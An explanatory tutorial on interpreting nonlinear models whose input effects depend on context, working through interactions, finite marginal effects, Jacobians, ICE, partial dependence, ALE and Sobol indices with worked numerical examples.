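# Interpreting nonlinear models when an input's effect depends on context

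## What a linear coefficient tells you and why a nonlinear model has no equivalent

A predictive model is a rule that turns inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and drug dose, into an output, such as that patient's risk of a stroke. Interpreting the model means working out how the output depends on the inputs. The effect of an input is how much the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. This effect describes the model, and the world may not behave the same way. The context is the values of all the other inputs in the case at hand. In many models that people find hard to interpret, including neural networks, the same input can raise the output in one context, lower it in another and do nothing in a third.

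Linear models do not have this problem, so it helps to see first what they provide.

### What one coefficient supplies

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results:

output = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a textbook, fits such a model to students' test scores and gets

reading = 7.15 + 0.504 × mathematics + 0.354 × social studies

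The size of the mathematics coefficient, 0.504, and its sign show how much predicted reading scores change with mathematics scores and in which direction. Of two students with the same social studies score, the one who is a point ahead in mathematics has a predicted reading score about half a point higher. This difference is the same for every student, strong or weak. The contributions also add up, so a student with 50 in both subjects has a predicted reading score of 7.1 + 25.2 + 17.7 = 50.0, and the 25.2 from mathematics would be the same whatever the social studies score was. The fitting procedure also gives the coefficient a standard error, here 0.063, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of students to another. A range of about two standard errors either side runs from 0.38 to 0.63. Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford (2023), in *A Simple Approach for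 Local and Global Variable Importance*, count measures of statistical evidence of this kind among the things that make linear models useful beyond prediction.

In a linear model, an input's effect is the same everywhere, so an analyst can move that input from any baseline, record the change and know the effect in all other cases. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, object to how often modellers do this with nonlinear models. They argue geometrically that, with ten inputs, moving one at a time away from a central case leaves more than 99.75% of the possible input combinations unexplored. They call the practice perfunctory unless someone has proved the model linear.

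### Curvature and interaction

A model can lose the single coefficient through curvature, through interaction, or through both at once, and the damage is quite different.

Curvature means that the effect of an input depends on that input's own starting value. If output = x², the slope is 2x, which is −2 at x = −1, zero at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Describing this effect takes a curve rather than a single number, but the same curve is valid in every context. A model that adds up one curve per input is therefore still easy to read, with a curve for each input in place of a coefficient.

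Interaction means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Saltelli and colleagues say two inputs interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs start at zero. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at zero, but raising both to 1 moves it to 1. A single curve of the output against x₁ cannot show this, because the curve is different for every value of x₂.

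Ordinary regression can handle an interaction if the analyst adds the product of the two inputs as an extra column. Ding does so with the test scores:

reading = 37.84 − 0.111 × mathematics − 0.220 × social studies + 0.0113 × mathematics × social studies

The coefficient of mathematics has gone from 0.504 to −0.111 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are the same, but the coefficient now measures the effect of mathematics for a student who scored zero in social studies, where the average is about 52. For everyone else the effect is −0.111 + 0.0113 × social studies, which is 0.23 for a student with 30 in social studies and 0.57 for one with 60. When Ding subtracts the average from each score before fitting, the coefficient is 0.481, the effect for a student with an average social studies score.

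So even with two inputs, the coefficient of mathematics is no longer the effect of mathematics once the equation includes their product. The reader can still calculate the effect with a line of arithmetic. But twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an analyst who writes the products by hand has to guess which ones matter.

### Context-dependence from a change of scale

A model can acquire interactions without any product term. Sometimes it is enough to measure the output on a different scale.

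Ding simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the output is the sum of two inputs and random noise. A regression of the logarithm on the inputs and their product gives the product term a coefficient of −0.018 (standard error 0.031), which is no evidence of interaction. Using the output itself instead of its logarithm, the same regression on the same cases gives a coefficient of 7.38 (standard error 0.65). Whether the inputs interact therefore depends on the scale used for the output.

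The most common case is the logistic model, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It is linear in the log-odds, where the odds are the probability p of a "yes" divided by 1 − p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Raising x₁ by one unit adds b₁ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b₁, a factor called the odds ratio. With b₁ = 1, the odds ratio is 2.72 for every case. The slope of the probability, however, is b₁ × p × (1 − p), which depends on the case's starting probability p.

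| Starting probability | Odds ratio for one unit | Slope of the probability | Probability after a one-unit increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 0.0475 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.731 |
| 0.95 | 2.72 | 0.0475 | 0.981 |

The same coefficient adds 23 percentage points for a person at 50% and 3 points for a person at 95%. Suppose a second input has a coefficient of 2.94, so switching it on raises a person's probability from 0.50 to 0.95. This also cuts the slope of the first input from 0.25 to 0.0475. The inputs interact on the probability scale even though the equation contains no product of the two. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* calls this a "natural" interaction.

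One could call the varying effect on probability an artefact and stay with log-odds, where the coefficient keeps every property it had in the linear model. Epidemiologists often do, and Ding finds contradictory advice across fields on which scale to use for interactions. But hardly anyone makes decisions in log-odds. Someone weighing a treatment's side effects against its benefit needs to know whether the benefit is 23 percentage points or 3. The choice of scale can also hide a finding. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, study a logistic-type model of how people form and drop friendships. They use data on friendships in Glasgow to examine two tendencies, returning a friendship and befriending the friends of one's friends. The probability scale shows a contrast that the coefficients do not reveal: the two tendencies reinforce each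 other in forming a friendship but partly substitute for each other in keeping one.

### The dose and type example

In the cases so far the effect shrinks or grows with context. It can also reverse, and a very small model is enough to show what happens to a coefficient then. Call it the dose and type example:

output = dose × type

Dose is measured relative to the usual dose and ranges from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. Type is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independent of dose. The slope for dose is +1 in cases of type +1 and −1 in cases of type −1, so raising the dose from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the output by 0.5 for type +1 and decreases it by 0.5 for type −1.

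Suppose an analyst fits a linear model with dose and type as inputs. Because the two are independent, the best coefficient for dose is the covariance of dose and output divided by the variance of dose. The covariance is the average of dose² × type, which equals the average of dose² (one third) times the average of type (zero), so the coefficient is 0. The coefficient for type is 0 for the same reason. The fitted model therefore predicts 0 for everyone and explains none of the variation in the output, even though dose and type together determine it completely.

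More data would not help, because zero is the correct value for what the regression estimates. A flexible curve would not help either, because the two types average to zero at every dose, so the best curve is flat. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues describe the same weakness in a more general method, which projects a fitted nonlinear model back onto its inputs to obtain something like coefficients. The projection captures only the part of the model that varies linearly with each input.

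A coefficient of 0 might at least make a careful analyst suspicious, but an uneven mix of types gives a more misleading result. If three quarters of the cases are of type +1, the average of type is 0.5, and so is the coefficient of dose. That looks like a moderate positive effect, but it is wrong for every case. If next year's data has a different mix, the coefficient will change even though the rule that produces the outputs has not.

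### Why a network's weights are not coefficients

A neural network also multiplies inputs by numbers, called weights, but they cannot be read like the coefficients in a regression table. Badger (2022) explains in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* that linear models are additive, whereas in a nonlinear model the effect of one parameter may depend on the precise values of the others.

A network small enough to write down shows the mechanism. Its building block is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Two such units reproduce the dose and type example exactly:

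unit A = max(0, dose + type)

unit B = max(0, −dose − type)

output = A + B − 1

If type is +1, the sum of dose and type is never negative, so unit A is on and unit B is off. The output is then dose + 1 − 1, which equals dose. If type is −1, unit B is on and unit A is off, and the output is −dose + 1 − 1, which equals −dose. Dose has a fixed weight of +1 in A and −1 in B, and type determines which unit is on. Adding the two weights gives 0, the same misleading figure that the regression produced.

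In a larger network of this kind, the slope of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all the routes from that input to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every unit on the route is on, which depends partly on the other inputs. With three layers of 100 units each, there are a million routes per input. Many networks use units that switch gradually, so their routes are partly open, but the slope still depends on context.

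The size of a single weight means little. Doubling the weights that lead into unit A and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output unchanged, so two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Badger therefore studies how the output responds to changes in the input instead of interpreting the parameters. Anyone can compute this response for a given case, but in general no single number describes an input's effect in all cases.

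### Where linear coefficients mislead too

Linear coefficients can mislead too, because they depend on which other inputs are in the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, whose association can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. When an analyst leaves an input out, the coefficient of a remaining input changes by the missing input's coefficient times the extent to which the two go together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination lowers flu cases by 2 per 100 people, that old age raises them by 5, and that old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the rest. Without age in the model, the coefficient of vaccination is −2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = +1, so vaccination appears to raise flu cases by 1 per 100 people.

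Coefficients can be hard to interpret even when the model includes every relevant input. If two inputs rise and fall together, the data contain few cases where one changes without the other, so the standard errors grow, and a chance error that raises one coefficient tends to lower the other. Logistic coefficients also depend on the amount of unexplained variation, so omitting an input can change them even if that input is unrelated to the others. Gotthardt and Steglich discuss this problem for network models. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or with heavily engineered ones, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

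Most of these failures arise when we use the model to draw conclusions about the world. The +1 coefficient for vaccination describes the model accurately, since raising that input by one unit raises the output by 1, but it misdescribes the effect of vaccines. The coefficient of 0 in the dose and type example fails even as a description of the model, because it misdescribes the rule that generates the output.

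### What interpretation is for

How much this matters depends on why someone wants an interpretation. Lipton found the motives in the research literature "diverse and occasionally discordant", but three recur.

One reason people interpret models is to find faults in them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a developer who may want to make sure that a text classifier does not base its decisions on the number of commas. An accurate account of the model's effects can settle this question because it is entirely about the model. People also interpret models to learn about the world, as when a regression shows a strong association between smoking and lung cancer and so gives scientists a hypothesis to test. That requires both an accurate account of the model and a reason to believe that the effect also exists in the world.

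The remaining purpose is deciding when to rely on a prediction. A loan officer deciding whether to accept or override a credit score needs to know how often the model errs on similar applicants. Effects that look sensible do not guarantee a low error rate, but they can still help with this decision. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and colleagues, a model is right half the time, no better than chance, and an explanation shows that it is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others. The explanation does not change the model's accuracy, but it helps the officer see where to rely on the model and where to ignore it.

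Trust in a model is warranted when people rely on it only as much as its reliability justifies for the use and conditions in question. Relying on it too much leads to misuse, and relying on it too little leads people not to use a good tool. The definition includes conditions because a model can do well on medical samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an explainable AI study, likewise ties calibrated trust to a system's capability under the conditions that users meet.

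Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's trustworthiness could change the trust. A user who trusts a model because of its polished screen design has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent. Researchers could test for this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse, and measuring trust again. If trust stays the same, something other than the model's quality was sustaining it.

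A plainer measure works for everyday use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, reduces appropriate reliance to two rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. One who accepts 85 of the 90 correct outputs and catches 7 of the 10 wrong ones scores 94% and 70%. An explanation that raises the first rate and lowers the second has made people more trusting, but their trust is not necessarily more warranted.

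## Measuring what one input does in one context

Even when no single coefficient describes an input's effect in every context, an analyst can measure that effect in one case by running the model, changing the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. This works for any model the analyst can run. The hard parts are choosing the change and not overinterpreting the result.

### The procedure for a single case

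The analyst first needs a question that a number can answer, such as how many more bike rentals a model would predict for a given day if that day were 5 °C warmer. "Does temperature matter for bike rentals?" is too vague. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) describes software for answering the more specific kind of question. The paper's model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and it predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather and the calendar.

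The analyst's question determines which input to change, by how much, and which output to follow. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that forecasts three variables of a chaotic system at once, so the analyst has to pick one of them or combine them into one number. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the usual choice is the probability of one class.

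The analyst also decides what stays fixed. In the simplest version every other input keeps its value, so the warmer day has the same humidity, wind and season as before. Two runs and a subtraction then give the effect:

effect = f(x₁ + h, x₂, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ)

Here f is the model, x₁ is the input of interest and h is the step. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues call this difference a forward marginal effect in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022). If the input is categorical, such as dry or rainy weather, the analyst changes the category instead of adding a step.

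In the bike data, raising the temperature on one day from 8 to 13 °C, with everything else unchanged, raises the prediction for that day by 2,699 rentals. A usable report of this result gives the starting point, the step and the units. It should also say how the analyst chose the case. Löwe and colleagues chose this day because it had the largest effect in the data. The average effect over all days is 307 rentals.

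### Slopes and the Jacobian

Dividing the effect by the step gives a rate of change, and letting the step shrink towards zero gives the local sensitivity, or partial derivative:

∂f/∂x₁ = limit of [f(x₁ + h, x₂, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ)] / h as h approaches 0

In the dose and type example, the slope for dose equals the type. A model with several inputs and outputs has one such slope for each pair of input and output. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input.

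An analyst who can only run the model can estimate the slopes by changing each input very slightly. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that this takes p + 1 runs for p inputs, or 2p runs if each input is changed in both directions. Software with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the slopes exactly using the chain rule, as Moon (2025) explains in *From Black-Box to White-Box*. Each layer has a matrix of weights W and a diagonal matrix D that holds the slopes of its units at the current input. The layer's Jacobian is D × W, and multiplying the layers' Jacobians in order, from the last layer to the first, gives the Jacobian of the whole network. The network's slopes depend on context because D changes from case to case.

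Moon prints the weights of a small network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of three units. Multiplying out the matrices at two different inputs gives these slopes:

| Slope | At input (0.3, −0.2) | At input (−2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 with respect to input 1 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Output 1 with respect to input 2 | −0.089 | −0.012 |
| Output 2 with respect to input 1 | −0.112 | 0.013 |
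| Output 2 with respect to input 2 | 0.097 | −0.028 |

All four slopes are much smaller at the second input, and both slopes of output 2 have changed sign. Moon attributes the smaller slopes to saturation, where the first-layer units have moved to a nearly flat part of their range. Moon says the squared sensitivities of the hidden units fall by a factor of three to five, but the printed weights give a far larger drop for some of them, from 0.470 to 0.002 for the first unit.

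### When the slope and the finite change disagree

In a linear model, the effect of changing an input equals the slope times the change. In a nonlinear model, the two can differ by any amount. Suppose a model outputs 0 when its input is below 30 and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 30, where it is undefined, but raising the input from 29 to 31 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Models built from decision trees have a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a tree divides the cases into groups and gives each group a constant output. The bike model is built from trees, so its slope for temperature is zero on almost any day, including the day when a 5 °C increase adds 2,699 rentals to its prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore regard derivatives as unsuitable for tree-based models.

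Smooth models can mislead in the same way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then levels off. At x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so the input looks almost irrelevant, yet moving x back to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The slope at x = 0 overstates the effect instead. It is 5, so multiplying it by a step of 1 predicts a rise of 5, but the output rises by only 0.993.

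A slope of zero is especially ambiguous. Both x² and x³ have zero slope at x = 0, but moving half a unit either way raises x² by 0.25, while x³ rises by 0.125 in one direction and falls by 0.125 in the other. Taking a step in each direction therefore distinguishes the two functions from each other and from a flat one. In deep networks, slopes can also vary almost like random noise between neighbouring inputs, a problem Sarpong and Commey call shattering. Averaging the slopes over slightly perturbed copies of the case gives a more stable result, but one that describes a neighbourhood rather than the case itself.

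Scholbeck and colleagues recommend using finite changes instead of derivatives, since a finite change is always exact for the step taken. This is good advice for measuring the effect of a particular change in a particular input. Derivatives are still useful in large neural networks, because one backward pass gives the derivative of an output with respect to every input, while finite changes need a separate run for each. An analyst with 10,000 inputs can use derivatives to pick candidates and then test those with finite changes, though this will miss any saturated input.

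### Choosing the step and its units

The size of the step should depend on the question. Scholbeck and colleagues give the example of body weight, where a doctor can interpret a change of one kilogram. If the model takes weight in grams, that change is a step of 1,000, and a default step of 1 would produce a tiny effect that makes weight look unimportant. When an input has no natural unit, a common choice is one standard deviation of that input. This makes inputs in different units easier to compare, but the effect then also depends on how much the input varies in the data.

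A longer step may move a case outside the model's training data. Scholbeck and colleagues train a random forest on inputs between −5 and 5, with an output that follows x² plus noise. A step of 1 moves every case above 4 outside the training range, and the effects there become erratic. In the bike data, a 5 °C rise moves 48 of the 731 days outside the observed ranges, and Löwe and colleagues' software can leave such days out. Checking each input's range separately does not catch every case outside the data, because two ordinary values can form a combination that never occurs.

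Step size also matters when finite changes are used to check calculated slopes. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes this problem in a weather model that supports automatic differentiation, whose code contains thresholds and switches between physical processes. The calculated slope follows whichever branch of the code is active, but a large step may cross into another branch, so the two can disagree even when the slope is correct. Repeating the check with several step sizes helps. If the effect divided by the step settles down as the step shrinks, the slope is a fair description of small changes.

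Even an exact effect gives no information about the path between the two endpoints. If 5 °C adds 2,699 rentals, 2.5 °C need not add half as many. Scholbeck and colleagues measure this by drawing a straight line between the two predictions and comparing it with the model along the way:

non-linearity measure = 1 − (mean squared gap between model and line) / (mean squared gap between model and its own average along the path)

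A score of 1 means that the model follows the line exactly, and a score below 0 means that the line fits worse than a constant would. For the model with a threshold at 30, a step from 20 to 31 scores about −2, which clearly warns that the line is a poor fit. But a fairly high score does not rule out a jump. A step from 29 to 31 scores 0.67 because the jump falls halfway along the step and the line passes through the middle of it.

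### Changing several inputs together

When inputs interact, adding up their separate effects does not give the effect of changing them together. For example, suppose the output is 0.5 when the dose is 0.5 and the type is +1. Raising the dose to 0.7 adds 0.2, and switching the type to −1 subtracts 1.0, so the separate effects add up to −0.8. Making both changes gives an output of −0.7, a change of −1.2. The difference of −0.4 is the interaction between the two changes in this case.

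The formula for a joint change is the same as before, with a step for each input. Löwe and colleagues raise the temperature by 5 °C and lower humidity by 10 percentage points. The average effect is 307 rentals for the temperature change alone, 108 for the humidity change alone and 414 for both together, so the two inputs barely interact on average. However, the joint effects differ widely from day to day, and an average interaction near zero can hide interactions that cancel out. The average non-linearity measure is only 0.36, so it is unsafe to scale these effects down to smaller changes.

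Changing several inputs together can be more realistic than changing one, since warm days tend to differ from cold ones in humidity too. But each additional change can push more cases outside the observed ranges. When Löwe and colleagues also reduce the wind speed by 5 miles per hour, 117 of the 731 days fall outside those ranges.

### An input's effect alone and in context

A single effect does not show whether the input would have done the same in other company. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measures this directly by comparing the effect of an input in the case at hand with its effect when the other inputs come from elsewhere. The method draws background data, which are reference cases from the training set, and mixes their values with those of the case. For each background case it runs the model on four combinations. With dose 0.5 and type +1 as the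 case to explain, and a background case with dose −0.4 and type −1, the four runs are:

| Dose taken from | Type taken from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the case | the case | 0.5 |
| background | the case | −0.4 |
| the case | background | −0.5 |
| background | background | 0.4 |

Four quantities follow, each an average over all the background cases:

in-context effect B = average of [f(case) − f(case with this input from background)]

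standalone effect A = average of [f(background with this input from the case) − f]

effect of the remaining inputs C = average of [f(case with this input from background) − f]

interaction effect D = B − A

For the single background case in the table, the in-context effect of dose is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 and the standalone effect is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. Over the full background data, where both types are equally common and the average dose is zero, the standalone effect is 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the in-context effect is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the whole effect of dose in this case comes from interaction. If a model adds an input's contribution to the rest, D is zero for every background case.

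Oh then gives each input one of six labels, using the first rule that applies. The rules use a threshold τ for the smallest effect worth counting, which by default is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the background data.

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both no larger than τ in size | No effect worth counting |
| Standalone | D is no larger in size than τ, or than a tenth of the larger of A and B | About the same effect alone and in context |
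| Reversed | A and B both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs | The context turns the effect around |
| Amplified | B is larger in size than A | The context strengthens the effect |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D | The context weakens the effect, and the other inputs make up at least half the loss |
| Gated | None of the above | The context weakens or blocks the effect and nothing replaces it |

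Dose in the running example is amplified, since A is 0 and B is 0.5.

Distinguishing the last two labels, redundant and gated, requires C, the effect of the remaining inputs. Two small models show why. Each has two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The "either" model outputs 1 if at least one input exceeds 0.5, and in our example both are high. The "both" model outputs 1 only if both inputs exceed 0.5, and in our example the first is high and the second is low. In both examples, the first input has a standalone effect of 0.25, an in-context effect of 0 and an interaction effect of −0.25. The in-context effect is 0 in the "either" model because the second input already makes the output 1, and in the "both" model because the second input keeps the output at 0. C is +0.25 in the "either" model, which makes the first input redundant, and −0.25 in the "both" model, which makes it gated.

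The labels depend on the background data as well as on the model. For example, in a case with dose 0.5 and type −1, the in-context effect of dose is −0.5. If the background is evenly split between types, the standalone effect is 0 and the label is "amplified". If three quarters of the background cases are of type +1, the standalone effect is 0.25 and the label is "reversed". Anyone who reports a label should therefore also report the background data.

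### How well the labels work

In one test, Oh checked whether the method could find the pairs of inputs that really interact, first in known formulas and then in models trained on noisy data from those formulas. On the formulas, it found essentially all of the pairs and no false ones. On the trained models, between 86% and 91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 94% to 95% for k-SII, an existing index that scores pairs of inputs using the same theory as the attribution method SHAP. For tree-based models, an exact version of SHAP's interaction values was about as accurate as Oh's method, or slightly better, and ran about ten times faster or more. These results give an analyst who only wants to know which inputs interact no reason to switch to Oh's method.

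The labels are more useful for describing how an input acts. In a test where the formula determined the correct answer, the size and sign of existing interaction values never distinguished redundant inputs from gated ones. Oh's method correctly identified 74% of the redundant cases, 76% of the gated cases, and 86% to 88% of all cases. But when Oh applied nearly the same rules to k-SII scores and added the combined score of all the other inputs, the rules identified 88% to 91% of all cases. The gain comes from including the remaining inputs in the comparison, which can also be done with existing scores.

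Labels on trained models matched labels on the true formulas 95% of the time, but agreement fell to between 60% and 70% when the threshold τ was a tenth as large. This agreement also does not mean that the labels describe relationships in the data. When one input was nearly a copy of another, a boosted-tree model relied mainly on one of them, and the copy was labeled "inactive" in 72% of cases.

In four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values (the same sign and a difference of at most 10%). Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had a SHAP value of 0.170 in one wine, where it was labeled standalone, and 0.175 in another, where it was labeled amplified. The comparison covers only inputs with a clear label other than "inactive", about a quarter of the total. Among these inputs, a classifier given only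 the SHAP value predicted the label correctly 37% of the time, worse than always predicting the most common label (47%).

In a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, the standalone effect of smoking is about $18,800 for smokers. The interaction effect changes sign at a body-mass index of 30, averaging +$7,198 for smokers at or above 30 and −$8,804 for those below. Together, the two effects raise the predicted charge by about $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second. These averages come from a test sample of 50 people, with only seven smokers in the heavier group.

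Oh compared the in-context effects of smoking status with the effects of switching it and found a correlation of 0.96. This correlation adds little evidence for the method, because the in-context effect of a yes-or-no input equals the effect of the switch multiplied by the share of background cases with the other value. The method also takes 1.4 to 15 times as long to run as a standard version of SHAP. Nobody has tested whether the labels help people make better decisions.

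### How far a single measurement reaches

Changing an input by a finite amount in one case shows how the model responds to that change in that case. If the model is deterministic, this result has no sampling error. It doesn't show what a different change would do, or what the same change would do in other cases. For example, Löwe and colleagues find that on days above about 16 °C, a further 5 °C lowers the bike model's prediction by 196 rentals on average.

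An input's measured effect on a model's prediction may also differ from its effect in the world. Lower humidity raises the predicted number of rentals, but temperature influences both humidity and people's willingness to cycle, so Löwe and colleagues decline to read the effect as causal. Even a model that predicts well can get such effects wrong. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to forecast a simulated fluid heated from below, for which they could calculate the true slopes. Finite changes to the inputs confirmed that each network's slopes correctly described that network. But the second most accurate network's slopes matched the fluid's no better than the least accurate network's did, with an average similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.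 The most accurate network's average was about 0.8.

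## Finding out how an effect varies across contexts

In the bike-rental model, a 5 °C rise adds 307 rentals to the prediction on average, but tends to lower it on warm days. Readers would miss this if they saw only the average, and would have to find it themselves in a list of all 731 daily effects. A useful summary gives the average, the spread around it and, where possible, the inputs that cause the spread.

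### Individual curves, partial dependence and heterogeneity

An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, extends the single-case measurement from one step to an input's whole range. The analyst takes one case, keeps its other inputs fixed, runs the model at a series of values of the input of interest and joins up the outputs:

ICE curve of case i at x = f(x, other inputs of case i)

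Averaging these curves at each value of x gives the partial dependence curve:

PD(x) = average over all cases i of f(x, other inputs of case i)

In the dose and type example, the ICE curve for dose is a straight line with a slope of +1 for every case of type +1 and −1 for every case of type −1. With both types equally common, the partial dependence curve is flat at 0, which doesn't describe any case in the data.

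The distance between the ICE curves and their average gives a measure of heterogeneity. Curves can also lie apart merely because other inputs shift the output up or down. If output = x₁ + x₂, the ICE curves for x₁ are parallel lines at different heights, and x₁ has the same effect everywhere. The analyst therefore first centres each curve by subtracting its own average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), whose main subject is a way of building models from regional curves, then defines heterogeneity as

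H = √(average over x of the variance of the centred curves at x)

At a dose of d, half the curves in the example are at d and half at −d, so their variance is d². The average of d² between −1 and 1 is one third, and its square root is 0.58. The output's standard deviation is also 0.58, so the flat average curve shows none of this variation.

An analyst can also plot the slopes of the ICE curves and their standard deviation at each value of the input. Here the slopes are +1 and −1 at every dose, with a standard deviation of 1. Either plot shows that the effect varies, but not which other input it depends on. That is obvious when the model has only two inputs. If it has twenty, the analyst can colour the curves by each candidate in turn, but this works only if the pattern is simple.

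### Accumulated local effects and inputs that go together

To compute one point on a partial dependence curve, the analyst sets the dose to the same value for every case, whatever its other inputs are. If inputs are correlated in the data, some of the resulting combinations never occur.

Suppose type always equals the sign of dose, so that all cases of type +1 receive more than the usual dose and all cases of type −1 receive less. The model is still dose × type, but on these data its output always equals the absolute value of dose. Partial dependence is still flat at 0. At a dose of 0.8, it averages outputs of 0.8 for half the cases and −0.8 for the other half. The second half are inputs that never occur in the data, because no case of type −1 has a positive dose.

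Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these combinations. The analyst divides the range of the input into intervals, usually with about equal numbers of cases in each. For every case in an interval, the analyst runs the model with the input at the upper edge and at the lower edge, leaves the other inputs alone and takes the difference. The curve is the running total of the average differences, shifted so that its mean is zero. With very narrow intervals this becomes

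ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value of x₁ up to x

The expectation covers only cases whose x₁ is close to z. With four intervals, the calculation for the changed example is:

| Interval of dose | Type of the cases in it | Average difference | Running total at upper edge | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
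| 0 to 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The result is |dose| − 0.5. In the original example, both types occur at every dose, so their differences cancel in every interval and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

The two curves measure different things. Partial dependence gives the model's average prediction if everyone were given dose x and the mix of types stayed the same. This would be useful to a hospital that plans to assign doses regardless of type, although the hospital would be relying on predictions for patients unlike any in the data. ALE describes how predictions change with dose among the cases that now receive about that dose. Neither curve describes the effect on a single patient. For a patient of type +1, raising the dose from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output by 1, while both curves give a change of 0.

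Suppose a second model ignores type and outputs the absolute value of dose. On the changed data, it predicts exactly as well as dose × type and has the same ALE curve, but its partial dependence curve is V-shaped, while that of dose × type is flat. The partial dependence curves differ only because the models give different outputs where there are no data, and the data give no reason to prefer either model's outputs there.

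*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends ICE curves and partial dependence for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. This is sound advice for describing a model on its own data, with some reservations. In the changed example, the slopes have zero spread at any given dose, so the interaction looks exactly like curvature. An ALE curve without spread therefore doesn't prove that the input acts alone. The curve also depends on the choice of intervals. With three equal intervals, the middle one contains both types, their differences cancel, and the point of the V becomes a flat stretch. ALE also needs its input's values to have an order, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that categories usually have none. Someone studying blood groups would have to choose an order.

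Averaging the model's output over the cases at each value of the input is simpler than ALE, but it mixes the input's effect with the effects of inputs correlated with it. If output = x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are always equal, the average output rises by 2 for each unit of x₁, while the ALE curve has the correct slope of 1. ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. It takes two runs per case, so 500 cases need 1,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for partial dependence at 20 values.

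### Morris and Sobol measures

Engineers and environmental scientists developed their own tools for this problem, called global sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) complain in *Position Paper* that machine-learning researchers have partly reinvented this work. For example, partial dependence is part of a method of decomposing functions that dates back to 1948.

The Morris method repeats the finite-change measurement at many random starting points. From each starting point, the analyst changes the inputs one after another and divides each change in output by the change in input. With n inputs and r starting points, this takes r × (n + 1) runs and gives r effects per input. For each input, the analyst then computes the mean of the effects, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation. For dose in the original example, every effect is +1 or −1,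 so the mean is about 0, the mean absolute effect is 1, and the standard deviation is about 1. Later researchers added the mean absolute effect because positive and negative effects can cancel in the plain mean, making an input like dose seem to do nothing.

Sobol's indices divide up the variance of the output instead:

first-order index of x₁ = Var(E[output | x₁]) / Var(output)

total index of x₁ = E[Var(output | all inputs except x₁)] / Var(output)

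The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed x₁. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone fixed every other input.

In the original example, the average output is 0 at every dose, so the first-order index of dose is 0. Once type is fixed, the output still varies with dose as much as before, so the total index is 1. Type has the same two indices. The totals add up to 2 because each includes the whole interaction. For independent inputs, an input's total index minus its first-order index, multiplied by the variance of the output, equals the square of that input's heterogeneity. Here the square is 1 × 1/3, so the heterogeneity is again 0.58.

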